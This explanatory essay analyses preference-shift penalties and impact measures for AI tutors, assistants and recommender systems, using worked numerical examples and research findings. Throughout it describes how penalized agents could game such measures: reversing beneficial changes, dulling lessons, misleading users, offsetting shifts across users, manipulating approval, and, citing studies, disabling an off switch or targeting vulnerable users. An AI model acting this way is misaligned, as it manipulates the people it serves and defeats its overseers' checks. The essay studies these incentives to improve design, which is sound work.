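Cancelling a preference change does harm when the change is the purpose of the help. Suppose a programme helps a smoker lose the craving for cigarettes. On a scale of 0 to 10, the craving would have stayed at 8 without the programme and falls to 2 with it, a deviation of 6. With a penalty weight of 2, the programme loses 12 points for each week the deviation lasts. If it received a single reward of 50 points when the craving subsided, it could keep the reward and avoid further penalties by bringing the craving back soon afterwards. The smoker would then lose the benefit they came for. The incentive to cancel is strongest when the treatment has worked best, because a larger fall in craving brings a larger penalty.

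Objectives other than penalties can also obstruct this kind of help. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the outset and maximizes that from then on. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

In the tutoring example, nobody hired the tutor to make the student love Italian, but the student and the school would both welcome the change. Cancelling it is also harmful, but the harm is easier to overlook because the student still passes and the tutor has fulfilled its contract. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans explain why such consequences usually lack protection. Designers tend to reward the sign that a task is complete,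 such as the vase leaving the belt. Most of the task's consequences receive zero reward, so only the penalty affects how the agent treats them.

Other changes are incidental. Someone who gets instant answers from an assistant may grow impatient with books, teachers and their own slow efforts. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomized trials with 1,222 participants on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance in the short term, but people then did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that the help leads people to expect immediate answers. The trials did not measure what people wanted, so they are only indirect evidence of an incidental preference shift.

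Cancelling an incidental change can benefit the person if they would want the change undone. For example, an assistant that restored someone's patience by giving hints before answers would probably be doing them a favour. But it could also restore their patience, and so lower the penalty, by making its own answers slow and poor, which would make it less helpful. Some incidental changes don't need to be undone. A traveller who uses a translation app may lose all patience with paper dictionaries and not mind.

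The formula penalizes a 1-point shift equally whether it is a new love of Italian or a new impatience with books. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related point about Bob and the conspiracy theories. The same influence can seem desirable if only the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. They conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right objective from a problem's formal structure.

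### Telling the changes apart

Designers could try to sort the changes without judging which are good. Lindner and his co-authors propose using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the task has a definite goal state, the designers would let the agent offset everything except what that state causes.

This works for the smoker, whose goal is to end the craving. The agent would have to leave alone the better sleep and the savings that follow. The same approach lets the agent repair a user's impatience, which comes from how an assistant answers rather than from finishing a piece of work. But the student's goal is to pass, and the student's liking for Italian comes from the lessons, not from passing. The graph therefore groups the liking with the open door, as something the agent may reverse. The designers could redefine the goal as speaking Italian well. That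 would protect any pleasure that comes from being able to speak it, but not a fondness for Italian films that the student picked up in class.

Arbital considers a different test, which accepts a consequence if most ways of completing the task would produce it. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, and very few lead to self-replicating paint. Arbital questions whether this test captures the distinction, because an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant should prevent a release of radioactivity even if a release of some size were typical of such shutdowns. The test also works badly for preferences. If nearly every fast assistant makes its users impatient, the test exempts that impatience as typical. If only an unusually good tutor inspires a love of Italian, that change would be atypical, and the tutor would be penalized for it.

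A simpler idea is to penalize change in only one direction, as truncated relative reachability does for objects. Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only decreases. For preferences, however, neither direction is good in general. A penalty that applied only when a liking weakened would allow the new love of Italian, but it would also allow a new love of gambling, and it would still penalize the programme that weakened the smoker's craving.

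A measure that ignores value can also lead the agent to choose the worse of two methods. Lindner and his co-authors imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. It may prefer a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste to one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Similarly, suppose the Italian tutor can get the student through the examination in two ways. The first raises the student's liking for Italian by 1 point. The second doesn't affect that liking but raises the student's dislike of public speaking by half a point. Over twenty weeks the tutor loses 40 points with the first method and 20 with the second, so it chooses the one that increases the student's dislike of public speaking.

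### Cancelling before the change happens

The tutor scores even higher if the student never comes to like Italian. Suppose it can add enough tedious drill to offset the appeal of the lessons, again for 3 points of effort, and the student still passes. The net shift is zero, so the tutor incurs no penalty and ends with 47 points, compared with 45 for discouraging the student later.

The tutor would even accept a lower chance of the student passing to achieve this. If a dull course took no extra effort but made the pass less certain, the tutor would prefer it to an inspiring course followed by discouragement as long as the chance of passing stayed above 90 per cent. Forbidding the tutor to discourage students after the examination would make matters much worse. An inspiring course would then be worth only 10 points, because the penalty would apply for all twenty weeks. A dull course that gave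 the student a 25 per cent chance of passing would be worth 12.5, so the tutor would choose it over an inspiring course that guaranteed a pass.

If the tutor cannot make its lessons dull, it can give fewer of them. Suppose the full course guarantees a pass and raises the student's liking by 1 point, while half the course gives an 80 per cent chance of passing and raises it by half a point. After the penalty, the full course is worth 50 − 40 = 10 points and the half course is worth 40 − 20 = 20. A tutor that could not discourage the student later would therefore stop halfway. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes both responses to a penalty with an inaction baseline. The agent may avoid pursuing its objective, or it may achieve the objective and then restore the outcome that inaction would have produced.

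An assistant can also cancel a preference change by giving misleading information. Suppose a homeowner asks how heat pumps work, and an accurate answer would make them want one. Under a penalty on preference change, the assistant has a reason to add an exaggerated account of the drawbacks, so that the homeowner ends up wanting a heat pump exactly as much as before. Accurate information often changes what people want, so an assistant that had to leave every preference unchanged could not give much of it.

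Cancelling a change in advance is harder to detect than cancelling it afterwards. The student's liking for Italian stays the same throughout, so surveys before and after the course show no effect. A test for offsetting would also miss it, because the tutor has not undone any earlier effect. Designers would have to train a second tutor without the penalty and compare its lessons and students with those of the first.

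### Paying for results that last

Krakovna proposed solving the vase problem by rewarding the agent in every state where the task stays done. Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that designers can reasonably expect a reward function to describe what an agent should achieve, but not everything it should avoid.

When a change is the purpose of the help, the reward for it can exceed the penalty. If the stop-smoking programme earns 15 points for each week without a craving and loses 12 to the penalty, it gains 3 points for each week the smoker stays free of cravings, so it has no reason to bring them back.

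The remedy does not by itself change the Italian tutor's incentives. Suppose the school replaces the single payment of 50 with 2.5 points for each of the twenty weeks in which the student holds a pass. A pass is permanent, so the tutor gets all 50 points whether or not it discourages the student. The totals are therefore still 10 and 45.

The school could instead reward the tutor for each week in which the student still knows enough Italian to pass. Discouraging the student too early would then lose the tutor points, because a student who loses interest stops practising and eventually forgets the language. But if a discouraged student remembers enough for another nine weeks, the tutor can leave the student's interest alone for eleven weeks and then discourage the student, who will forget the language only after the last reward. This plan earns 50 − 22 − 3 = 25 points, still well above 10.

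*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections to the remedy, all of which apply to preferences. One is that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for other side effects. Suppose the stop-smoking programme has a slow method that takes four weeks to work, and a fast one that works at once but leaves the smoker dependent on the programme's messages, a further shift of 1 point. Over twenty weeks, with a reward of 15 points a week, the slow method earns 48 points and the fast one 20. At 30 points a week, the slow method earns 288 and the fast one 320. The reward must be more than 12 points a week to protect the cure, but if it is more than 22, the programme will choose the method that creates the dependence.

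Many tasks also have no finished state to reward. An assistant that answers questions every day gets a small reward for each answer and never finishes helping its user. A designer could reward each day on which the user remains well informed, but that condition is much vaguer than an intact vase, and the assistant might not be the cause of it.

The remaining objection concerns the tutor's incentive to avoid shutdown. If the school rewards the tutor once, at the examination, the tutor loses nothing by being switched off afterwards. If the school gives it 2.5 points a week and switches it off after week five, the tutor loses 37.5 points. The tutor could prevent this by making the student want to keep it. Raising the student's attachment by 1 point would incur a penalty of 2 points a week, less than the 2.5 points it would preserve. A weekly reward meant to protect one preference can therefore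 give the tutor a reason to change another.

The penalty can also encourage an agent to resist shutdown without any continuing reward. In their 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a gridworld with an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only decreases, but not when it counted all differences. The agents that disabled it included one with undiscounted, truncated relative reachability, a penalty that had kept the vase safe under the same baseline.

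### Naming the good preferences

The school could protect the student's interest directly by paying the tutor extra for each week in which the student still likes Italian at least 1 point more than they would have without the tutor. The difficulty, which does not arise with the vase, is that the payment has to match the penalty almost exactly.

The penalty takes 2 points a week for as long as the interest lasts. If the school awards less than about 1.85 points a week for the interest, the tutor still gains over twenty weeks by cancelling it. If the school awards more than 2, the tutor gains from the interest itself. At 3 points a week, a tutor that flattered the student, gave inflated marks and showed films all term would gain a net 20 points from the student's enthusiasm, even if the student learned no Italian. Between 1.85 and 2 points, with a small allowance for the effort involved, the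 tutor has little reason to destroy the interest or manufacture it. Over 200 weeks the lower limit rises to 1.985, which leaves almost no safe range.

Even a payment inside the range cancels the penalty on changing the student's liking for Italian, which in effect exempts that preference. If the tutor's owner also pays the tutor a commission on further courses, nothing remains to stop it from inflating the student's enthusiasm to sell them.

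An agent rewarded for producing a preference can do so by teaching, but also by flattery, pressure or deceit, and it gets the same reward for each. A reward for an intact vase creates no comparable temptation, because there are few ways to keep a vase whole that its owner would object to. Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that a wrong choice of objective can lead an AI to push people towards certain preferences by deceit, manipulation or coercion. Whoever writes the reward must also decide which preferences are good for someone else. That may be easy when a smoker has asked to be rid of a craving, but it is much harder when the student is wondering whether to give up a law degree and move to Rome.

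The designers could leave such decisions to the people affected. Arbital suggests that even an impact measure that doesn't distinguish good effects from bad might help choose which effects to ask the operators about. Lindner and his co-authors similarly suggest treating a large penalty as a signal to ask for feedback. The tutor would then report that the student has come to like Italian and ask whether to leave the interest alone. If the student said yes, the penalty would stop.

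Asking the student would prevent many bad cancellations, but it makes the student's approval valuable to the tutor. Arbital notes that if programmers can approve particular consequences, the AI may have an incentive to influence what they approve. After one penalized week, the student's consent would leave the Italian tutor 38 points better off, and the tutor has spent months learning to influence the student's opinions.

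## What the proposed preference-shift penalties reward

The shopping assistant and the Italian tutor both faced a simple penalty, a weight multiplied by the distance between a preference and its baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested a penalty for recommender systems in simulation, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) proposed a limit on influence. Both use more elaborate measures that add up influence over every step, so an agent cannot escape them by restoring a person's preferences just before the end. But the ways they measure a shift leave other loopholes.

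### Pleasing three versions of the same user

In the 2022 model, a recommender shows a user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. Each item x and the user's preferences u are lists of numbers, and the engagement from the item is their dot product, x · u. In the simulation, items and preferences are points on a unit circle, so engagement depends only on the angle between them. Engagement is 1 when the item matches the preferences exactly, 0 when the two are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

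Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network on records of slates and choices. The network estimates the user's next preferences, and a fixed formula, the choice model, turns that estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions fit the actual choices. Designers can then simulate an unreleased recommender by drawing a slate from the recommender and a choice from the network, adding both to the history, and repeating. Two other networks estimate what a user wanted at the start and what that user would have come to want under a different recommender.

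The researchers listed "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and measured how far users departed from them, rather than trying to define a bad shift. In one safe shift, users keep their initial preferences. The other is the natural preference shift, ideally the way preferences would develop in someone who could see and digest all the available content. The researchers approximated this with a recommender that picks at random. They accepted that no such list would be complete and that the penalty would therefore also fall on some harmless changes.

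With vₜ for the preferences under a safe shift, the distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

At each step, one takes the item the user actually chose and subtracts the engagement it would have produced under the safe preferences from the engagement it did produce. The recommender's objective is total engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from the initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from the natural-shift preferences. Collecting the terms at each step gives

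(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(engagement now) + ν₁(engagement by initial preferences) + ν₂(engagement by natural-shift preferences)

The experiments weighted the three terms equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The recommender therefore tries to please three versions of the user: the present one, the one who first arrived, and the one who would have emerged under random recommendations. (The paper's pseudocode adds D to the reward where the text subtracts it. Anyone who copied it literally would be rewarding shifts.)

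### Ten steps around a circle

The researchers generated 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each to train and check the networks. They then studied users whose preferences started at around 130 degrees on the circle. Two regions attract these users, one at 80 degrees and a stronger one at 270. Users in those regions choose more predictably, so it is easier to get engagement from them. The simulated users also shift their preferences towards what they expect to see more of, judging by what is most common in the current slate. A recommender can therefore move them by filling slates with one kind of content.

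Under random recommendations, the users drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over all ten steps, with no penalty, drove them to 270 degrees. The researchers compared it with a myopic recommender, which considers only the next step, and trained a penalized version of each. Each score below is a total over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories, with a maximum possible score of 10. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

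| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural-shift preferences | D from initial | D from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Ten-step, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Ten-step, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, the ten-step recommender got the most engagement by showing people things their earlier selves would, on balance, have slightly disliked. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent.

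These recommenders learned from the simulated users directly, and the researchers scored them with full knowledge of how those users' preferences change. Real designers would have to rely on the trained networks. When the researchers trained the recommenders on choices simulated by the networks, the penalized one still did much better, with a combined score of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalized one. But the networks badly underestimated the worst shift, which came from the unpenalized ten-step recommender in the table. They put its distance from natural-shift preferences at 3.53, when the true figure was 8.58. This is probably because the training data came from recommenders that mostly chose at random, so it included few users whom a recommender had pushed steadily in one direction. A penalty based on such estimates would be too low for the recommenders that shift preferences the most.

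### Small shifts, late returns and outside changes

Suppose a recommender has moved a user 60 degrees from the safe preferences and shows items that match the new taste. Each step then adds 1 − cos 60°, or 0.5, to the distance. Because the distance accumulates, steering the user back late reduces the total only a little. Nine steps at 60 degrees add 4.5, and returning the user for the tenth avoids only another 0.5.

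The penalty for small shifts is very low. Holding someone's preferences at a 10-degree shift adds about 0.015 to the penalty at each step, while a 60-degree shift adds about 33 times as much. A recommender that could profit from many slight shifts would therefore incur almost no penalty for them.

The penalty also gives the recommender a reason to undo helpful changes, even though it consists only of engagement terms. Suppose the initial and natural-shift preferences coincide, and a good recommendation has moved the user 60 degrees away from them. If the recommender could pick each item exactly, its best score on the three equally weighted terms would be 2.65 a step while the shift lasts and 3 a step once the user is back. Steering the user back therefore gains it about 0.35 for each remaining step. A recommender rewarded only for present engagement would score 1 a step in either case, so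 it would have no reason to steer the user back.

The two safe shifts can also conflict. The simulated users start at 130 degrees and drift towards 80 without any steering. The recommender can score at most 2.75 a step with a user who has reached 80, but 2.81 with one who has stopped halfway, at 105, so it gains slightly by interfering with a drift it did not cause.

Carroll and colleagues warned that using the initial preferences alone would produce "a system that actively tries to keep the user preferences static". They combined several terms partly to avoid relying on any single way of valuing a shift. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) found the reasoning promising but wrote that "the execution is lacking", because the penalty ignores which shifts people welcome. One of the two researchers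 dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that achieved this with well-chosen recipes would be doing what its user wanted, but the penalty would count the change as a departure from both safe shifts.

### Shifts that add nothing to the distance

D compares preferences only by the engagement that the user's chosen item produces under each. Suppose the safe preference is at 130 degrees, the recommender has moved the user to 70, and the user picks an item at 100. The item is 30 degrees from both preferences and produces the same engagement under each, so D is zero even though the two preferences are 60 degrees apart.

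Having more than two dimensions leaves more room for this. Someone who watches only cookery videos might turn against vaccines because of remarks the presenters make. If the person enjoys the cookery exactly as much as before, the new hostility adds nothing to D. It would count only if the recommender showed something about vaccines and the person picked it.

The learned model has a similar weakness, because it infers preferences from choices. Carroll and colleagues note that different beliefs about a user's preferences can lead to identical predictions, though this caused no problems in their simulation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a user study that suggests it could matter with real people. Some participants strengthened or weakened a belief in the direction an AI suggested without changing their stance. A model trained only on their final answers would have recorded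 no change.

This weakens the protection that a running penalty gives against slow manipulation. Under D, an assistant that needs five weeks to build up a shift could spend them showing items that the customer would rate equally under the old and new preferences, and incur a penalty only in the week when the customer makes the lucrative choice. It would need to shift the customer's preferences through something other than the items themselves, such as flattering reviews. The experiment did not test this, because the simulated users could be influenced only by what was in their slates.

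### A bonus for what people have outgrown

D is a plain subtraction, so it can be negative, unlike the deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues compared, which use either absolute differences or decreases alone. For the penalized ten-step recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. On average, its users chose items that would have suited their original tastes better than their current ones. Because the objective subtracts D, the recommender received a bonus for this.

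The bonus does not depend on whether the recommender caused the change. Suppose a listener's taste has moved 60 degrees over the years for reasons unrelated to the recommender. An item that matches the old taste produces engagement of 0.5 now and would have produced 1 at the start, so it contributes −0.5 to the distance from initial preferences. This gives the recommender an incentive to keep playing songs that match the old taste.

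Negative values also make D unreliable as a test before release, one of the uses the researchers propose for it. If a recommender has moved a user by 60 degrees and then alternates between items that suit the new taste and items that suit the old one, the contributions are +0.5 and −0.5. The total is zero after every second step, even though the user never moves back.

A heavier penalty makes matters worse. The weight on present engagement is 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, which reaches zero when ν₁ and ν₂ are both one half. If both are 1, the recommender's score at each step is

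−(engagement now) + (engagement by initial preferences) + (engagement by natural-shift preferences)

Suppose a user's initial and natural-shift preferences are the same, and the recommender shows exactly what those preferences favour. If the user still loves these items, the score is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If the user has come to hate them, it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The recommender therefore gains by turning people against things they used to love. Carroll and colleagues avoid this because they choose the weights on the three engagement terms directly and keep them positive. But a designer who started with the penalty and kept raising it until the manipulation stopped could pass the point where the sign changes. Taking the absolute value of the difference at each step would prevent this. With both weights at 1, the recommender would score 1 for leaving the user alone and −5 for creating the hatred. Absolute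 values would not help with the user who moved from 130 degrees to 70, because the difference there is already zero.

In their later paper, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that scoring by earlier preferences can also reward an agent for changing someone. In their example, adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates every further step at −10. An assistant that scores outcomes by his initial preferences has a reason to push him into poetry and keep him there. So does one that scores by natural-shift preferences, since Derek would have kept the ambition if left alone. D would be strongly negative throughout, because Derek initially valued the life he now cannot stand.

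The 2024 paper also considers a version of Bob's case in which he believes the conspiracy theories from the start. If Bob later stopped believing them by chance, an AI that scored outcomes by his initial preferences would do best to expose him to the theories again, steering him back to the baseline against his present wishes.

### What the simulation leaves open

The 2022 experiment provides little evidence about reversal, because its design gave the recommender no way to benefit from it. Engagement came in steadily, and users could not sign or buy anything that would keep benefiting the recommender after their preferences returned. It would therefore not be surprising if the recommender planned no reversals, and the published results might not reveal them if it did. The scores are totals averaged over many users, and the plots show the distribution of the whole group's preferences at each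 step. That distribution could look much the same throughout even if individual users' preferences shifted and returned at different times.

The simulation was also favourable to the penalty in some respects. The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from shifting preferences, assumed they knew how users choose, and modelled no beliefs except expectations about future slates. They expect real users to be more complicated.

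Nobody appears to have tried the penalty on real users since. Later work shows that even measuring the shifts would be difficult. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that establishing that a recommender has manipulated anyone is hard, and that calling a particular shift harmful involves a dispute about values. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) looked for preference manipulation in Amazon's book recommendations and found no conclusive evidence of it. It used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how much effort users need to change their preferences.

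*Tailored to you* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, followed 992 people who asked either a personalized or a non-personalized language model for advice every day for five days. Several of the changes over that period came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization. The comparison with a random recommender would count such changes as natural, because the person keeps using the service in both cases.

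Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) penalize something easier to define, the consumption of harmful content. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, they balance it against clicks while accounting for how recommendations change users' interests. In tests on partly simulated film data, their methods produced more clicks and less consumption of harmful content than the alternatives. Designers who use this approach must say which content is harmful, but they do not have to decide what a user's preferences ought to have been. The approach optimizes recommendations for the state in which users' interests have settled, so it ignores temporary shifts along the way.

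Any measure based on averages can understate large changes in a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to win approval from simulated users, some of whom approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them from their background, encouraged their harmful behaviour, and behaved properly with everyone else. If an assistant moved 2 per cent of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and left the rest alone, the average would move by only one point.

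### A budget and a cap on influence

Kanwal and Tran's constraint, which they call bounded influence, uses such an average. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at step t, π the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and π₀ a reference policy that serves as the baseline. The divergence at step t is

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where E stands for the expected value and d is a measure of distance. The budget B limits the sum of the divergences over all steps, and the cap δ limits each one.

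Because the cap limits distance from the baseline rather than speed, it can allow an abrupt swing and forbid a gradual change. Suppose δ is 2 on the shopping customer's ten-point scale. The cap allows the assistant to shift the customer's liking by 4 points in a week, from 2 above the baseline to 2 below it, because the distance never exceeds 2. It does not allow the assistant to let a liking grow from the baseline by a tenth of a point a week for half a year, because the distance would pass 2 in week 21.

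The budget doesn't penalize influence that stays within it, and it rewards quick reversals. Suppose B is 6, and the customer places large orders in weeks two, five and eight, each worth 30 points to the assistant if the customer's liking is 2 points above the baseline that week. If the assistant raises the customer's liking in week two and leaves it raised, it uses up the budget by the end of week four and has to return the liking to the baseline after a single order, for a net gain of 29 points. If it returns the liking to the baseline after each order, every shift uses 2 units of the budget, and the assistant gets all three orders, for a net gain of 87 points.

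With steady gains of 3 points a week, the assistant would do best to wait until week eight to shift the customer's preferences. It could then hold the shift for the last three weeks and earn 9 points without having to steer them back. The sum ends in week ten, so what the customer wants after that doesn't count against the budget.

A real speed limit would make quick reversals use much more of the budget. If the assistant could move the customer by at most half a point a week relative to the baseline, a shift of 2 points would have to pass through 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the way up and again on the way down. The shift and its reversal would use 8 units of budget instead of 2, more than the whole budget in the example. In general, a gradual shift of size m and its removal use m²/v units, where v is the speed limit. But the limit would also slow down an agent that was repairing an unwanted shift.

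A strict budget can force the Italian tutor to cancel the interest it inspires. A student who likes Italian 1 point more than the baseline for twenty weeks uses 20 units. With a budget of 6, the tutor must discourage the student after six weeks or teach in a way that inspires less interest, however much the school would pay for the full course. Kanwal and Tran propose choosing the reference policy to suit the setting. In education it could be a human tutor, so that any enthusiasm a human would have inspired no longer counts against the budget. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when the path a person is already on is harmful, as in addiction.

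Bounded influence is one of five constraints in the proposal, and the others would prohibit some of what it allows. One forbids an agent to make people's factual beliefs less accurate. That would rule out an assistant that misled its customer about prices, but not one that tried to influence the customer's mood.

### Opposite shifts that cancel out

The constraint measures the distance between expected preferences, so it averages over possible outcomes first. Suppose a news recommender gets more clicks from committed partisans of either side than from readers with no fixed views. For one such uncommitted reader, it tosses a coin to decide whether to push them 3 points to the left or 3 points to the right. The expected shift is zero, so the recommender uses none of its budget and stays within any cap, although the reader is certain to end up 3 points from where they would have been. Kanwal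 and Tran write the budget as a limit on what actually happens, but their formula gives the same value however the coin lands. Changing the distance measure would not help, because it would still compare the same two averages.

When one policy serves many people, the average is also taken over them, so the agent can offset a shift in one person with an opposite shift in another. Suppose the shopping assistant has 100 customers. Fifty are well off, and raising their liking for the expensive brand by 2 earns the assistant 3 extra points a week from each. The other fifty seldom buy it, and lowering their liking by 2 loses the assistant 1 point a week from each. Without a constraint, the assistant would shift the first fifty and leave the others alone. With a budget of 6, that plan moves the average by 1 point and uses up the budget in six weeks. The assistant must then either restore the first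 fifty and give up the extra income, or lower the other fifty's liking by 2. The second option returns the average to the baseline and still earns 150 − 50 = 100 extra points a week, so the budget gives the assistant a reason to manipulate fifty people it would otherwise have left alone.

The 2022 penalty doesn't create this particular incentive. It sums a separate amount for each user, so a bonus for one user doesn't reduce the penalty for shifting another. An average of D over all users could still be close to zero even if many users had shifted a lot in opposite directions.

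One remedy is to measure the distance for each person and then average. The news reader's divergence would then be 3 whichever way the coin fell. But this requires knowing what each person would have wanted without the agent, and an experiment can never show the same person both with and without it.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how much can be learned in that situation. If half of users click under the old version of a website and half click under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every clicker stop and every non-clicker start. Kallus proves that, except in special cases, even unlimited data from a randomized experiment cannot determine the share of people who were worse off. The data can only bound that share, and the bounds narrow when the experimenters know more about each person.

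The same method applies to wants. Suppose half of the customers would want the brand if there were no assistant, and half want it when there is one. The share who stopped wanting it because of the assistant could then be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. If the designers can also tell the two groups of fifty apart, and find that the share wanting the brand rose from 50 to 90 per cent in one and fell from 50 to 10 per cent in the other, the range for all customers narrows to 20 to 30 per cent. Dividing customers into groups would therefore expose this assistant if the designers used the same groups as the assistant did.

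Comparing whole distributions instead of averages, as Carroll and colleagues (2024) do when they define influence, would also detect more changes. By that definition, the coin-tossing news recommender influences its reader because it turns a moderate into a partisan of one side or the other. But the comparison can still miss an exchange of preferences when it is applied to a population as a whole. If half the users prefer jazz and half prefer folk, and a recommender converts each half to the other's taste, the distribution stays the same even though every user has changed.

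The networks from the 2022 paper could estimate what each person would otherwise have wanted, which would allow a separate limit for each user. Their errors would then matter more, because a network that understated one person's shift by half would let the agent shift that person's preferences by twice the limit.

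## Which baselines remove the incentive, and what each one costs

The 2022 penalty and the limit on influence both depend on an estimate of what a person would otherwise have wanted. How "otherwise" is defined determines whether an agent can lower its penalty by undoing a preference shift. Krakovna, writing as Vika in 2020, reported that researchers then considered the stepwise inaction baseline the best choice because it gives an agent no reason to undo its own work or interfere with other changes. Applied to preferences, this baseline stops reversals, but it also greatly reduces the penalty for lasting manipulation.

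### Six baselines

Besides the starting-state, initial inaction and stepwise baselines, designers can use the natural preference shift, which is what the person would come to want under a reference policy such as a random recommender. Two other baselines let an agent undo some of its effects but not others.

One of these baselines restarts the initial inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. The designers forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing from that moment on. The 2020 post offers this as a fallback for designers who cannot write a reward that protects finished work. Once the agent has its 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, the vase is intact in the new baseline, so putting it back on the belt would add to the penalty.

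The other is the future inaction baseline, which Naiff and Goel describe. The designers compare what would happen if the agent followed its plan over a coming period, the window, with what would happen if it stopped acting now. Both futures include the effects of what the agent has already done, so those effects add nothing to the penalty.

The table assumes a running charge and a shift that lasts until the agent removes it.

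| Baseline | Reversal after a one-off gain | Cancelling a change that has happened | Interference with ordinary change | Reason for repair | How long a lasting shift adds to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every week |
| Initial inaction | Yes | Yes | No, if the baseline includes the same chance events | Yes | Every week |
| Natural shift under a reference policy | Yes | Yes, beyond what the reference policy would cause | No, on the same condition | Yes, beyond what the reference policy would cause | Every week |
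| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | No | No | Once, though the forecast can make that charge large |
| Initial inaction, reset at each reward | No | Only before the reward | No, on the same condition | Only before the reward | Until the next reward |
| Future inaction | Within the window | Within the window | No, on the same condition | Within the window | Until the window ends |

All six baselines leave the agent a reason to prevent preference changes, because any change, welcome or not, adds to the penalty at least once. The Italian tutor does this with its tedious drill.

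### When the help itself changes the person

The starting-state baseline kept the vase safe in the 2019 tests, but only because the vase was whole at the start and the designers wanted it whole at the end. Some help with preferences likewise keeps them as they were at the start. Suppose a retired pianist's love of playing would fade from 7 to 3 without a practice app, and the app keeps it at 7. The deviation from the starting-state baseline is zero, so the app has nothing to undo. The deviation from the initial inaction baseline is 4, which gives the app an incentive to let the love of playing fade.

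Much other help is meant to change the person, such as a programme that reduces a smoker's craving. Without the programme, the craving would have stayed at its starting level, so the starting-state baseline and the no-programme baseline are the same. A penalty measured from either one gives the programme the same incentive to bring the craving back.

The starting-state baseline also gives the assistant an incentive to interfere with natural preference change, and this incentive grows over time. At a penalty weight β of 10, the assistant is losing 10 points a week by the end because the shopping customer's preference has drifted naturally from 4 to 5. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents care more about novelty and social approval, that older people give more weight to close relationships, and that choosing something can make people like it more. A tutor that stayed with a child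 from age seven to seventeen would have an incentive to keep the child's preferences as they were at seven.

In return, the designers don't have to estimate how the person's life would have gone otherwise. They can ask the person about their preferences at the outset, although Kanwal and Tran point out that people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options.

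### Chance events and reference policies

Initial inaction removes the reason to interfere, but Krakovna and colleagues proved this only for environments without chance events. In their example, a person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone when that happens and avoid breaking the vase itself the rest of the time. To get both behaviors, designers must compare the agent's effects with the course events actually took, not with an average of all possible courses.

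The same difficulty arises with the shopping customer. Suppose a friend has a one-in-ten chance of introducing the customer to the expensive brand, which would raise their liking for it by 5 points. On average, the introduction raises the baseline by half a point. If it happens, the customer is 4.5 points above that average, and the assistant loses 45 points a week until it talks them out of their new taste. If it does not happen, the customer is half a point below the average, and the assistant loses 5 points a week until it raises their liking for the brand. To prevent both, the baseline must include the introduction if it happened and leave it out if it did not. A simulator can do this by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues found it unclear how to do it outside one.

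The estimate also gets harder over time. After five years, the designers must estimate how the customer would have changed over all five years without the assistant, whereas the stepwise baseline requires only a forecast for the latest week.

A reference policy baseline compares the system's effect with that of an ordinary policy instead of with the effect of doing nothing. Suppose the school's reference is an average human tutor, who would raise a student's liking for Italian by 1 point. With a penalty weight of 2, a software tutor that raises it by 1.5 loses 1 point a week, or 20 points over twenty weeks, so it gains by discouraging the student until the increase is only average. A tutor whose lessons don't increase the student's liking at all loses 40 points, which gives it a reason to create some enthusiasm by whatever means it can.

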